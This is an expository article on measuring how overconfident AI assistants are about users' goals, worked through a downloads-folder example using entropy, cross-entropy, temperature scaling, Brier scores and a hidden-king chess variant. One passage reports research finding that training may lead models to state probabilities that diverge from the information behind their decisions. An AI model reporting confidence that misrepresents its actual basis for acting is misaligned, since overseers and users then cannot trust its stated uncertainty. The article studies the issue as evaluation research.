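# Measuring overconfidence in AI assistants' inferred beliefs about user goals

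## What it means to be overconfident about a user's goal

AI assistants take requests in ordinary language and carry out tasks such as answering questions, writing code, booking travel and rearranging files. Most run on large language models, which produce text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). People rarely put everything they want into a request. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "book a flight to London", which omits the budget, the departure time and the traveller's tolerance for layovers. Researchers call such a request underspecified. An assistant that acts on it anyway has settled on one reading, and *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) reports that language models often do this without acknowledging other readings.

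We can treat the guess behind such an action as a belief over goals, which is the set of probabilities an assistant gives to the different things a user might want. "Belief" here refers only to these probabilities and makes no claim about an inner life. The belief is overconfident when it gives the goals it favours higher probabilities than the rate at which users actually have those goals.

In an invented example, a user types "clean up my downloads folder", and four goals are plausible. The table compares the assistant's belief in each goal with the share of users who have that goal when they send this message in this context.

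| Goal | Assistant's belief | Share of users |
|---|---|---|
| A: sort the files into subfolders | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| B: delete duplicates | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| C: delete old files | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| D: move everything to another drive | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Sorting (A) is the most common goal, so the assistant's best guess is sound, but the assistant assigns it too high a probability. Its belief implies that 10% of users want something other than sorting, when 40% do. Because probabilities sum to one, any excess on A lowers the total probability left for the other goals. The error is proportionally largest for D, which 20% of users want but to which the assistant assigns a probability of only 2%.

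### Confidence about the goal and confidence about the answer

An assistant can perform the wrong task perfectly. Suppose this assistant always sorts, and does so correctly 99 times in 100. The chance that a user gets what they wanted is then 0.60 × 0.99, or about 0.59, but the assistant would estimate it as 0.90 × 0.99, or about 0.89. Checking the sorting would not reveal this gap, because nearly every file would be in the right subfolder.

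*Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) makes the same distinction for question answering. It describes an idealised system that translates a question into a formal database query and then runs the query. Uncertainty can arise in the translation, if the question has several meanings, or in the lookup, if the database is incomplete. In the paper's experiments, the probabilities that language models assigned to their answers helped somewhat to identify missing knowledge but could not identify ambiguous questions.

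An assistant that acts should respond differently to uncertainty about the user's goal than to uncertainty about how to meet it. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent asked to "find me a shirt". The agent may have low confidence because many similar products match, in which case it should search carefully, or because the user named no size or colour, in which case it should ask. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these cases, so Matsnev has the model report one score for its next action and another for whether the request is complete. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) proposes checking whether different plausible readings of the goal lead to different actions. If they do, the assistant needs information from the user. If the right action is still uncertain once the goal is clear,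 the assistant lacks knowledge and should look things up.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) show in *From Answers to Interpretations* that the variation in a model's answers can understate or overstate its doubt about the user's goal. "What is the tallest building in the world?" may get the same answer whether the user means the highest occupied floor or the highest tip, so identical answers can hide two possible goals. A model that is sensitive to phrasing may also answer two wordings of the same request differently, which makes a clear request look ambiguous. Across three benchmarks, scoring the interpretations directly separated ambiguous from clear inputs slightly better than scoring the answers did, but neither method scored high (63.3 and 60.9 respectively, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect).

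### Why one case cannot show overconfidence

Calibration is agreement, across a collection of cases, between stated probabilities and how often the stated outcomes turn out true. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition, using an example with three possible labels: among all the cases to which a model assigns 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the first label should be correct in 90%, the second in 7% and the third in 3%. A weaker and more common version checks only the top probability, so among all the cases where the model's top label gets 0.90, that label should be correct in 90%.

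One user wanting the files on another drive does not by itself show that the assistant was overconfident. The assistant gave that outcome a probability of 0.02, so it should happen occasionally. But even a few users can provide strong evidence. If 0.90 were the right probability for sorting, six or fewer users in a group of ten would want it in only about one of every eighty such groups.

Real requests seldom repeat exactly, so evaluators usually pool different requests that received the same confidence, which can hide overconfidence. Suppose each downloads message is pooled with three other requests for which the assistant also has 0.90 confidence in its favoured goal, and that goal is always right. The pooled success rate is (0.60 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.90, so the assistant looks perfectly calibrated even though it is still just as overconfident about every downloads message.

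### Four ways to read a belief

Nobody can observe an assistant's belief directly, and whether it looks overconfident can depend on how it is measured. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared several measures on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI worker has to find it among 24. The user's goal here is the piece the person means. Only the worker sees the pieces, so "the pink piece" may fit more than one. Over 554 placements, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picked the right piece 53% of the time. Its average confidence in the chosen piece was 0.97 when calculated from its token probabilities, but 0.55 when the researchers separately asked it for probabilities over all the pieces. The first measure makes the model look very overconfident, while the second nearly matches its accuracy. The researchers also measured behaviour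 by replaying the dialogues, and the model asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instruction turns.

**Token probabilities** come closest to what a language model computes. They are hard to attach to goals because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a multiple-choice format. Suppose a user tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when several bowls are on the counter. A language model writes four candidate plans labelled A to D, the system adds a fifth option, and the model then predicts a single letter. The probabilities of the five letters serve as scores for the options.

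A score of this kind applies to a particular wording, and different wordings can share a meaning. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) gives the example of a medical prompt for which a model assigns "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15. Rewording the prompt without changing the facts may shift these to 0.20 and 0.40. The more likely phrase has changed, but the two phrases mean the same thing and their probabilities still total 0.60. Dixon argues that even this total needs checking against known cases before anyone reads it as the probability of urgency. Token probabilities are also not always available. Poelitz and colleagues could not obtain them for the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

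**Stated numbers**, or elicited beliefs, need no such access because the experimenter asks the assistant for them, but it is uncertain whether they relate to how the assistant acts. A printed "70%" may reflect rounding or a habit of following instructions, as Dixon notes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, add that training may teach a model to state distorted probabilities. Using medical diagnosis tasks, they asked for the probability and the decision in separate conversations and found that the decisions carried information about the patient that the stated numbers lacked, though only a little for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, put 16 differently framed questions about each case to a range of models and found that one underlying number predicted the most capable models' responses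 well. Their cases were kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles and the results of social science experiments, so the finding applies to users' goals only by analogy.

We can measure **the spread of repeated interpretations** by asking the model a hundred times what the downloads user wants. If it names sorting ninety times, the estimated probability is 0.90. The count depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters the output. At zero, the model nearly always gives the same answer, whatever the underlying probabilities. Nahum and colleagues use a variant that takes less computation, in which the model lists several clarified versions of a request in a single response. They group the versions that mean the same thing and use each group's share of the list as its probability. But a list can give a far-fetched reading as much room as an obvious one. "Whose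 face is on the ten-dollar bill?" probably concerns American money, yet the Canadian and Australian readings may each take up a line. To correct for this, they ask the model how likely each reading is, so the method again relies on probabilities the model states.

A model's consistency is also poor evidence that it is correct. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models up to twenty times for the probability that a traveller would choose each of 300 airports. Each model's top-ranked airports soon stopped changing. But models of different sizes from the same Llama family had the same top five in fewer than 13% of the situations tested, so they cannot all have been right about the traveller.

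**Actions**, finally, depend on both the assistant's belief and how it weighs the consequences of acting or asking. Dong and colleagues reason that an assistant should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the burden on the user. Suppose a correctly chosen task is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a question reveals the goal but carries a penalty of 0.2. An assistant that assigns a probability of 0.90 to the user wanting sorting expects 0.90 from going ahead and 0.80 from asking, so it goes ahead. With the accurate probability of 0.60, it would ask. Overconfidence does practical harm by making the assistant skip that question, but skipping a question doesn't prove overconfidence. An assistant with an accurate belief would also go ahead if it set the penalty at 0.5. Yamin and colleagues raise the same problem for medical agents that skip follow-up questions: the agent may be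 too sure of the diagnosis, or it may be avoiding a burden on the patient. Likewise, an assistant nearly certain that the user wants old files deleted may still ask first because deletion is hard to undo.

### Choices that precede any measurement

Each of these readings requires a set of possible goals. In the puzzle, the pieces determine this set. For open requests, the experimenter or the model must list the goals, and the list is usually short. Saparina and Lapata expect at most five interpretations, which they find covers most cases in existing datasets. A goal missing from the list can't receive any probability, however many users have it.

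How finely the list divides goals matters just as much. If the experimenter splits sorting into sorting by type, by date and by project, the assistant's 0.90 may become three entries of 0.30. The assistant then looks less confident, although it still weighs sorting against deleting in the same way. If the experimenter merges B and C into "delete something", the comparison becomes 0.08 against 0.20. No division is correct in itself, but a sensible one separates goals that call for different actions and groups those that differ only in wording. The experimenter should fix the division before looking at results. Some cases will still be borderline, such as the two readings of "tallest building", which don't need to be separate for the first answer but may need to be for the next question.

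A user may also want something other than the listed goals. Ren and colleagues add "an option not listed here" to every set of robot plans, and Dixon separately tracks the probability of phrases outside the declared states. Without such an entry, all the probability is divided among the listed goals. Suppose the shares in the table covered only users who wanted one of the four things, and a fifth of all senders wanted something else. The true share for sorting would drop from 0.60 to 0.48, and an evaluation confined to the four goals would understate the assistant's overconfidence.

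The last choice is whether to treat one user's goal or the spread of goals across users as the truth. Reducing the spread to a majority vote is a serious mistake. If an evaluator marks sorting as the correct reading of every downloads message because most users want it, the assistant is right every time, and its 0.90 confidence looks slightly too cautious, while an accurate belief of 0.60 looks far too cautious. Baan and colleagues demonstrated this effect on sentence pairs, each labelled by a hundred people. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the human proportions exactly had a calibration error of 0.25 against the majority label, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model.

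The alternative is to compare whole distributions. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) uses separate scores for how far a model's choices differ from a human panel's and whether the model's certainty exceeds the panel's level of agreement. Such excess certainty is overconfidence only if the model knows nothing about the individual beyond what the panel's proportions reflect. Suppose the owner of the downloads folder has moved its contents to an external drive every January for five years, and it is January. A belief of 0.90 in D may then be justified, even though only a fifth of all users who send the message want that. The proper comparison is with users who share that history, but an evaluator may find very few.

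## Entropy and cross-entropy as measures of overconfidence

The downloads example gives both the assistant's belief, q, and the true shares of users, p, so we can calculate how overconfident the belief is. The surprisal of a user's goal is minus the logarithm of the probability the assistant gave it. Sorting (A) has a surprisal of −ln 0.90 = 0.105, and moving everything to another drive (D) has a surprisal of −ln 0.02 = 3.912. These values are in nats because the logarithm is natural, and dividing them by 0.693 converts them to bits.

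### Expected and actual surprisal

Entropy is the average surprisal that would result if users' goals followed the belief itself:

H(q) = −Σ q(g) ln q(g)

The sum runs over all the goals g. Cross-entropy is the average surprisal that results when goals follow the true shares:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(g) ln q(g)

Even a perfectly accurate belief suffers some surprisal, because users differ. That unavoidable part is H(p), the entropy of the true shares. The rest is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the cost of holding the wrong belief:

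KL(p, q) = H(p, q) − H(p) = Σ p(g) ln [p(g) / q(g)]

It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The table works through the four goals.

| Goal | q | p | −ln q | q × (−ln q) | p × (−ln q) | p × (−ln p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sort | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.063 | 0.306 |
| B: delete duplicates | 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.996 | 0.150 | 0.240 | 0.202 |
| C: delete old files | 0.03 | 0.12 | 3.507 | 0.105 | 0.421 | 0.254 |
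| D: move to another drive | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.912 | 0.078 | 0.782 | 0.322 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | H(q) = 0.428 | H(p, q) = 1.506 | H(p) = 1.085 |

(The last column appears to add up to 1.084 only because its entries are rounded.) The KL divergence is 1.506 − 1.085 = 0.421.

If the assistant's belief were accurate, the average surprisal would be 0.428. It is actually 1.506. The difference, 1.078, is the overconfidence gap. Adding and subtracting H(p) splits it into two parts:

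H(p, q) − H(q) = KL(p, q) + H(p) − H(q) = 0.421 + 1.085 − 0.428 = 1.078

The first part is the loss added by the wrong belief, and the second (0.657) is how much more users' goals vary than the belief implies. Some studies compare only entropies, using an ideal learner as the reference, which captures only the second part. Suppose another assistant swapped the true probabilities of A and D, giving 0.20 to sorting and 0.60 to moving the files. The entropy of its belief would equal H(p), but its gap would be 0.439.

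Exponentiating these quantities makes them easier to interpret. An entropy of 0.428 corresponds to a choice among e^0.428, or about 1.5, equally likely goals. A cross-entropy of 1.506 corresponds to about 4.5, which is more than the four goals on the list, so the assistant would have had a lower cross-entropy if it had given every goal a probability of 0.25.

Each goal's contribution to the gap is [q(g) − p(g)] ln q(g). Sorting contributes −0.032, deleting duplicates 0.090, deleting old files 0.316 and moving the files 0.704. The excess probability on sorting therefore widens the gap mainly because of which goals it was taken from. Two thirds of the gap comes from moving the files, a goal that a fifth of users have and the assistant almost ruled out.

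### One revealed goal per request

Because real requests seldom repeat, an evaluator rarely knows p, but the gap doesn't require it. For n requests, let qᵢ be the assistant's belief about request i and gᵢ the goal that its user turned out to have. The estimate is

mean surprisal − mean entropy = (1/n) Σ [−ln qᵢ(gᵢ) − H(qᵢ)]

The requests can all be different, and each needs only one revealed goal. The KL divergence is harder to estimate because it requires H(p), and one user per request gives no information about how much users' goals vary for that request.

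Suppose ten people send the downloads message, and six want sorting, one wants duplicates deleted, one wants old files deleted and two want the files moved. Their mean surprisal is 1.496, so the estimated gap is 1.068, close to the exact value. Another sample of ten could easily give a different estimate. If the assistant's belief were accurate, individual surprisals would have a standard deviation of 0.97, because most users would have very low surprisal and a few would have very high surprisal. The mean over 100 users would typically be within about 0.1 of the entropy, so a gap of 1.078 in a sample of that size would be very hard to attribute to chance.

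A perfectly calibrated assistant has a gap of zero apart from this sampling noise, because goals occur at the rates its beliefs give. Miscalibrated beliefs can also have a gap of zero. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, relate the comparison to ordinary calibration. They start from the usual check on the top probability, replace "right or wrong" with surprisal and the top probability with entropy, and then require the two to agree only on average, not separately at each level of entropy. Their "entropy calibration error" is entropy minus cross-entropy, so overconfidence makes it negative.

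### What happens when the belief is softened

The gap also measures how fast cross-entropy would grow if the assistant became slightly more confident. To sharpen or soften a belief, raise each probability to a power β and divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

q(g; β) = q(g)^β / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ q(g)^β

Values of β above 1 sharpen the belief, and values below 1 soften it. The temperature T is 1/β, so a higher temperature gives a softer belief. A language model's temperature setting performs the same operation on token probabilities, but here the evaluator applies it to the probabilities of goals, after the assistant has produced them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that applying the temperature to the probabilities gives the same result as applying it to the model's internal scores, so the method also works on elicited beliefs. Raising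 the temperature of the text output would not necessarily soften a belief over goals in the same way, since Mattei and Loureiro dispute the common claim that a higher temperature makes a language model's text more diverse.

The cross-entropy of the adjusted belief is

L(β) = −β Σ p(g) ln q(g) + ln Z(β)

The derivative of ln Z(β) is the average of ln q(g) under the adjusted belief. The slope of L is therefore

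L′(β) = Σ q(g; β) ln q(g) − Σ p(g) ln q(g)

At β = 1, where the belief is unchanged, the first sum is −H(q) and the second is −H(p, q), so the slope is the gap, H(p, q) − H(q). In the downloads example, raising β by 1% should add about 0.01 × 1.078, or 0.0108 nats, and direct calculation gives the same figure. Mattei and Loureiro prove that at any other β, the slope is the adjusted belief's own gap divided by β.

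The gap is therefore zero wherever cross-entropy reaches its minimum. The curve L(β) bends upwards throughout, except when every belief is uniform, so it has at most one minimum. If the gap at β = 1 is positive, softer beliefs would lower the assistant's cross-entropy, and if it is negative, sharper ones would. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 tested yes-or-no forecasts by fitting β. When the best-fitting β was between 0 and 1, Cox concluded that the "probabilities vary too much".

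For the downloads belief, the best β is about 0.42, a temperature of about 2.4. The softened probabilities are 0.576 for sorting, 0.170 for deleting duplicates, 0.137 for deleting old files and 0.116 for moving the files. Cross-entropy falls from 1.506 to about 1.142, and entropy rises from 0.428 to the same value. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) proves that entropy always rises with temperature unless the belief is already uniform. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) attributes a classifier's overconfidence to its low-entropy output and reports that fitting the temperature also raised entropy and lowered average surprisal there.

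The softened belief is still 0.057 nats above the floor of 1.085. Softening preserves the order of the goals, and the assistant ranks the three less common ones in reverse, with deleting duplicates above deleting old files and moving the files last. The closest a belief could get to the floor without changing this order is 0.028 nats, by giving sorting 0.60 and each of the others 0.133. The remaining 0.029 arises because a single temperature cannot set the four probabilities independently. More flexible corrections can reorder the goals, but Mattei and Loureiro warn that they have many more parameters and are harder to fit on small samples.

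Softening at the best temperature removes 0.364 of the 0.421 KL divergence and leaves 0.057. An assistant mostly needs to be less sure to correct the part that softening removes, but correcting the rest requires better information about what users want.

### Where the gap misleads

A uniform belief always has a gap of zero. With four goals, the surprisal is ln 4 = 1.386 for every user, whatever the true shares, and the belief's entropy is the same. Such an assistant isn't overconfident, but it has learned nothing from the request. The gap is therefore useful for diagnosing overconfidence but is a poor training target, since an assistant could eliminate it by ignoring its users.

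Small samples can hide overconfidence. If all ten users in a sample want sorting, the mean surprisal is 0.105 and the estimated gap is −0.323, which suggests underconfidence. Even if 0.90 were exactly the right probability, this would happen in about 35% of samples of ten. Mattei and Loureiro show that whenever the favoured option is right in every case, cross-entropy keeps falling as the belief gets sharper, so the fitted temperature goes to zero and the corrected belief becomes completely certain. One safeguard they mention is to let the fit soften beliefs but never sharpen them.

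Overconfidence on some requests can also cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose every request has two possible readings. In half of the requests, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.90 to the reading it favours and is right 80% of the time. In the other half, it assigns 0.75 and is right 95% of the time. With two readings, the gap simplifies to (confidence − accuracy) × ln [confidence / (1 − confidence)]. The gap is 0.10 × ln 9 = 0.220 in the first half and −0.20 × ln 3 = −0.220 in the second. The overall gap is therefore zero, even though the assistant's confidence doesn't match its accuracy in either half.

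Cao and colleagues suggest grouping cases by entropy, which would expose the problem in this example by separating the two halves, whose entropies differ (0.325 and 0.562). Grouping by entropy cannot separate requests that received identical beliefs, so the pooling problem described earlier remains. For those requests, the evaluator has to group by something else, such as task type or conversation length. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (2025) treats a predictor's entropy as its forecast of its own loss and connects the accuracy of that forecast to multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups of cases as well as overall.

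The opposite problem arises when an assistant assigns zero probability to a goal that the user turns out to have. The surprisal is then infinite, and so is the average over any set of requests that includes that one. This is especially likely when beliefs are estimated from repeated samples. If a model's underlying probability for moving the files is 0.02, there is a 13% chance that none of 100 samples will mention it. The estimate would then be zero because of the sample size, and would be weak evidence about the model.

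The usual remedy is to mix in a small amount of the uniform belief. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) does this in its proofs to limit the effect of extremely small probabilities. With four goals, a 1% mixture gives an excluded goal a probability of 0.0025 and a maximum surprisal of 5.99 nats, while a 0.1% mixture gives 0.00025 and 8.29 nats. If a fifth of users want the excluded goal, switching from one mixture to the other changes cross-entropy by 0.46 nats. An evaluator should therefore fix the mixture in advance and report how many cases depended on it.

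An evaluation should report mean entropy and mean cross-entropy separately, along with the value for a uniform belief, because the gap between the two means can be zero whether the assistant knows the user's goal or has no idea what it is. It should give a margin of error for the gap and break the gap down by group, since overconfidence in one group can cancel underconfidence in another. It should also report accuracy and average confidence in the favoured goal, because a few very large surprisals can dominate the gap. Where the true shares are available, H(p) and the KL divergence show how much of the surprisal was avoidable.

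Entropy cannot substitute for cross-entropy, because the two can give different pictures of how a model's confidence relates to success. In *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, Guo (2025) had one model read mathematical solutions written by two others and calculated both quantities for the correct answer after each step. Entropy fell steadily during solutions that ended correctly and, in the harder subjects, stayed flat or rose during those that ended wrongly. Cross-entropy showed no consistent difference between correct and wrong solutions and was often lower in the wrong ones.

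### Confidence compared with accuracy

The simplest alternative is to subtract accuracy from average confidence. The assistant assigns sorting a probability of 0.90 and is right 60% of the time, so it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. This number is easier to explain than 1.078 nats, and one extreme case cannot dominate it.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measures overconfidence in AI agents that carry out tasks by typing computer commands. Each agent read a task description and estimated its chance of success before starting. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the average estimate exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for the large model GLM-5.2, and by 22 and 38 points for the much smaller Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the models lowered their estimates, but their success rates fell further, so the differences grew to 15, 24 and 41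 points. Qwen3.5-9B predicted an 88% chance of success on one task that it failed in all 32 attempts. Because the agents estimated only their ability to complete a stated task, these figures do not show whether they misjudged what anyone wanted.

Subtracting accuracy from confidence ignores how the assistant divides the remaining probability, which is the part of its belief that matters after a correction. Suppose another assistant assigns 0.60 to sorting, 0.38 to deleting duplicates and 0.01 to each of the other goals. Its confidence in sorting exactly matches its accuracy. But once a user rules out sorting, it will assign 95% to deleting duplicates, when only 20% of those users want that. Its overconfidence gap is 1.091, slightly larger than the original assistant's.

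Like the gap, the average difference lets opposite errors cancel. A reliability diagram reduces that risk by sorting cases into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. Expected calibration error is the average absolute distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. In the two-reading example, average confidence is 0.825 and accuracy is 0.875, which looks like slight underconfidence. Separate bins for 0.75 and 0.90 give a calibration error of (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15, which reveals the larger errors, but one wide bin covering both gives only 0.05. Because calibration error uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether the assistant was overconfident or underconfident.

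Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative to minimising cross-entropy, in which an evaluator chooses the temperature that matches confidence to accuracy. For the downloads belief, confidence in sorting reaches 0.60 at a temperature of about 2.2, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at 2.4. The two methods differ because cross-entropy also depends on the less common goals.

### Scores that reward honest probabilities

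Scoring an assistant by the probability it gave to the goal that proved true rewards overconfidence. An assistant that reports the true shares scores 0.60² + 0.08² + 0.12² + 0.20² = 0.42 on average. One that claims to be certain of sorting scores 1 when a user wants sorting and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.60. An assistant always maximizes its average score by putting all its probability on the most common goal. *InfoChess* (Murphy, 2026) uses this score for a board game so that human players needn't spread probabilities over the whole board, but the score is unsuitable for measuring calibration.

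A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, because its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. Surprisal qualifies: its average is H(p) + KL(p, q), which is lowest when q equals p. The Brier score is another. For each request, take the difference between each goal's probability and the outcome (1 for the true goal and 0 for the others), square the differences and add them up. Lower is better. The expected score is

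[1 − Σ p(g)²] + Σ [q(g) − p(g)]²

For the downloads belief, this is 0.5792 + 0.1314 = 0.7106. The first term is unavoidable and the second comes from the belief being wrong, so they correspond to H(p) and the KL divergence.

The table applies these scores to five beliefs that an assistant might report about the same users.

| Reported belief | Entropy | Cross-entropy | Gap | Brier score | Probability on true goal |
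|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true shares | 1.085 | 1.085 | 0 | 0.579 | 0.421 |
| The assistant's belief, softened | 1.142 | 1.142 | 0 | 0.595 | 0.399 |
| Uniform | 1.386 | 1.386 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 |
| The assistant's belief | 0.428 | 1.506 | 1.078 | 0.711 | 0.552 |
| Certain of sorting | 0 | infinite | infinite | 0.800 | 0.600 |

Both proper scores rank the true shares first, but only the Brier score ranks the assistant's belief above a uniform one. The results differ because the assistant gave moving the files a probability of only 0.02. Surprisal grows without limit as a probability approaches zero, while the Brier score for one request can never exceed 2. Cross-entropy's heavier penalty is appropriate if nearly ruling out a goal could lead an assistant to do something irreversible, but the Brier score is safer if the small probabilities are mostly noise from sampling or rounding.

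The Brier score can also separate calibration from the ability to tell easy cases from hard ones. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace the score to a 1950 paper by Brier and its decomposition to Allan Murphy's work in 1973, both in weather forecasting. They use the decomposition to compare ways of organising forecasting agents, because two systems with the same total score can have different weaknesses. For a yes-or-no event, such as whether the favoured goal is right, the squared error of the confidence alone splits as follows:

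Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between confidence levels and should be high. Reliability, despite its name, is the calibration error and should be low. In the two-reading example, overall accuracy is 0.875, so uncertainty is 0.875 × 0.125 = 0.1094. Accuracy in each half differs from this average by 0.075, so resolution is 0.075² = 0.0056. Reliability is (0.10² + 0.20²) / 2 = 0.0250, and the total is 0.1094 − 0.0056 + 0.0250 = 0.1288. Most of this score comes from the difficulty of the requests, and the total alone would not show the miscalibration.

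The same caution applies when comparing models. Suvarna and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.21 for GLM-5.2 and between 0.30 and 0.40 for the smaller models on the 100-task benchmark. GLM-5.2 succeeds in about 73% of single attempts and Tmax-9B in about 55%. If the Brier scores are computed on single attempts, the uncertainty terms for these two models are about 0.20 and 0.25, so part of the difference in their scores would remain even if both were perfectly calibrated.

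### The origin in text prediction

The comparison between entropy and cross-entropy comes from research on predicting text. Braverman and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model's probabilities predict its own text as well as they predict human text. They measured the model's cross-entropy, which is its average surprisal on human text. They then let the model write, feeding each generated word back in as context, and measured the entropy of its next-word probabilities after 700 words. For an accurate model, this entropy should nearly equal the cross-entropy. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) still uses this condition to define a calibrated language model.

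All four language models that Braverman and colleagues tested had too much entropy. GPT-2's cross-entropy on human text was equivalent to choosing among 23.7 equally likely next words, while the entropy of its own text was equivalent to choosing among 61.2. In nats per word, these are 3.17 and 4.11, an overconfidence gap of −0.95. By this measure the model was underconfident, and its long texts drifted into incoherence. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of each complete text to the power that minimizes cross-entropy, then renormalizing, makes entropy equal cross-entropy. This is the temperature result given above, applied to whole texts. It is impractical for whole texts because the normalizing constant Z is a sum over every possible text, but with four goals the sum has only four terms.

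Cao and colleagues repeated the comparison on newer models with up to 72 billion parameters, using Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions. Instruction tuning is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before it, entropy was again too high and grew as the text got longer. Larger models were hardly better on ordinary text but moderately better on code. Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised cross-entropy. Both changes shift the gap between the two measures towards overconfidence, and some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. The size of the effect varied between model families.

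These results do not transfer directly to goals. Much of the excess entropy in long texts builds up because the model conditions on its own earlier mistakes, which cannot happen when it assigns probabilities once to a short list of goals. The entropy of text also includes variation in wording, so tuning may lower it by making an assistant's phrasing more uniform without changing its beliefs about the user's goals. Measuring overconfidence about goals requires the assistant's probabilities for the goals themselves and a record of which goal each user had.

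## What can be checked when the goal stays hidden

Calculating cross-entropy requires knowing the user's true goal, and users seldom state it in full. They accept a result, complain about it or stop replying. An evaluator can compare these reactions with what the assistant's belief predicted, but that tests only part of the belief. Measuring how much this comparison misses requires a setting that records both the hidden truth and the partial view of it. Murphy provides one in InfoChess, a chess variant in which players score by working out where the opponent's king is.

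### A game about a hidden king

InfoChess has no captures, so players use their pieces only to see the board and to block the opponent's view. Every piece reveals the squares next to it. Rooks and bishops also reveal squares along the lines on which they move in ordinary chess, until an enemy pawn blocks the view. All other squares are hidden. On each turn, a player moves one piece one square, then the king one square, and assigns each square a probability that the opposing king is there. A game lasts 25 turns per side.

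Murphy wrote several computer players. When the opposing king is in view, they all give its square a probability of 1. When it isn't, the simpler players spread their probability evenly over the fogged squares and ignore any earlier sighting. The others use a learned belief model, a small neural network that takes in the history of the board as the player saw it. Murphy trained this network on 10,000 games by minimising cross-entropy against the kings' true positions. One kind of player in those games made every move at random. The other moved its pieces to uncover as many squares as possible but still moved its king at random, so neither kind used the king's moves to hide it.

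The strongest player was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Its reward on each turn was the difference between the two players' scores, so it gained by finding the opposing king and by concealing its own. In about 65% of its training games, the opponent used the learned belief model to look for the player's king.

Murphy tracked three quantities during play:

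- **Belief entropy** is the entropy of a player's belief about the king's square.
- **Oracle cross-entropy** is the average surprisal the player would suffer if someone revealed the king's square on every turn.
- **Observer cross-entropy** is the average surprisal at what the player actually sees, which is either the king on a particular square or no king at all.

Suppose a player assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the king being on each of three squares, and then makes a move that reveals only the first. If the king is on the third square, the oracle surprisal is −ln 0.2, or 1.609. The player learns only that the king is not on the first square. They had given that outcome a probability of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the observer surprisal is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. The observer surprisal would be the same if the king were on the second square.

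Oracle cross-entropy largely tracked belief entropy during the games, so the overconfidence gap was small. Only players with the learned belief model could have shown a gap, because a uniform belief always has a gap of zero.

The two quantities diverged in matches against the reinforcement-learning player. Observer cross-entropy, which showed little in games between weaker players, also indicated a mismatch late in games against this opponent. Murphy takes this as a sign that the opponent moved its king contrary to the belief model's predictions.

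The belief model had not trained on such an opponent, so the result fits the idea that calibration on familiar people may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But this opponent had also been rewarded in training for making the belief model wrong. The players that hide their kings by a simple rule also differ from those in the training games, and Murphy mentions no deviation against them, although the comparison covers only selected pairings. The result is a good reason to test an assistant separately on kinds of users missing from its training data, but it cannot be used to estimate how badly the assistant would do with them, because few users are practised at defeating its guesses.

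### From the king to the user's goal

Murphy applies the measures only to the game, so extending them to an assistant is an inference. The king's square corresponds to the user's goal, and the visible squares to what the user's reactions reveal. Oracle cross-entropy is then the cross-entropy described in the previous section. Observer cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the user's reactions, such as acceptance or complaint, and can be computed without a record of the goal.

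The assistant's own behaviour affects what it can learn about the user's goal. If it sorts the downloads folder and the user objects, it learns that sorting wasn't the goal but may not learn what the user wanted instead. Asking an open question first could have revealed the goal directly.

The main difference from InfoChess is that an assistant can ask the user about their goal. An InfoChess opponent benefits from staying hidden, while a user usually wants to be understood and will often answer a question. An assistant may therefore have an easier task than an InfoChess player.

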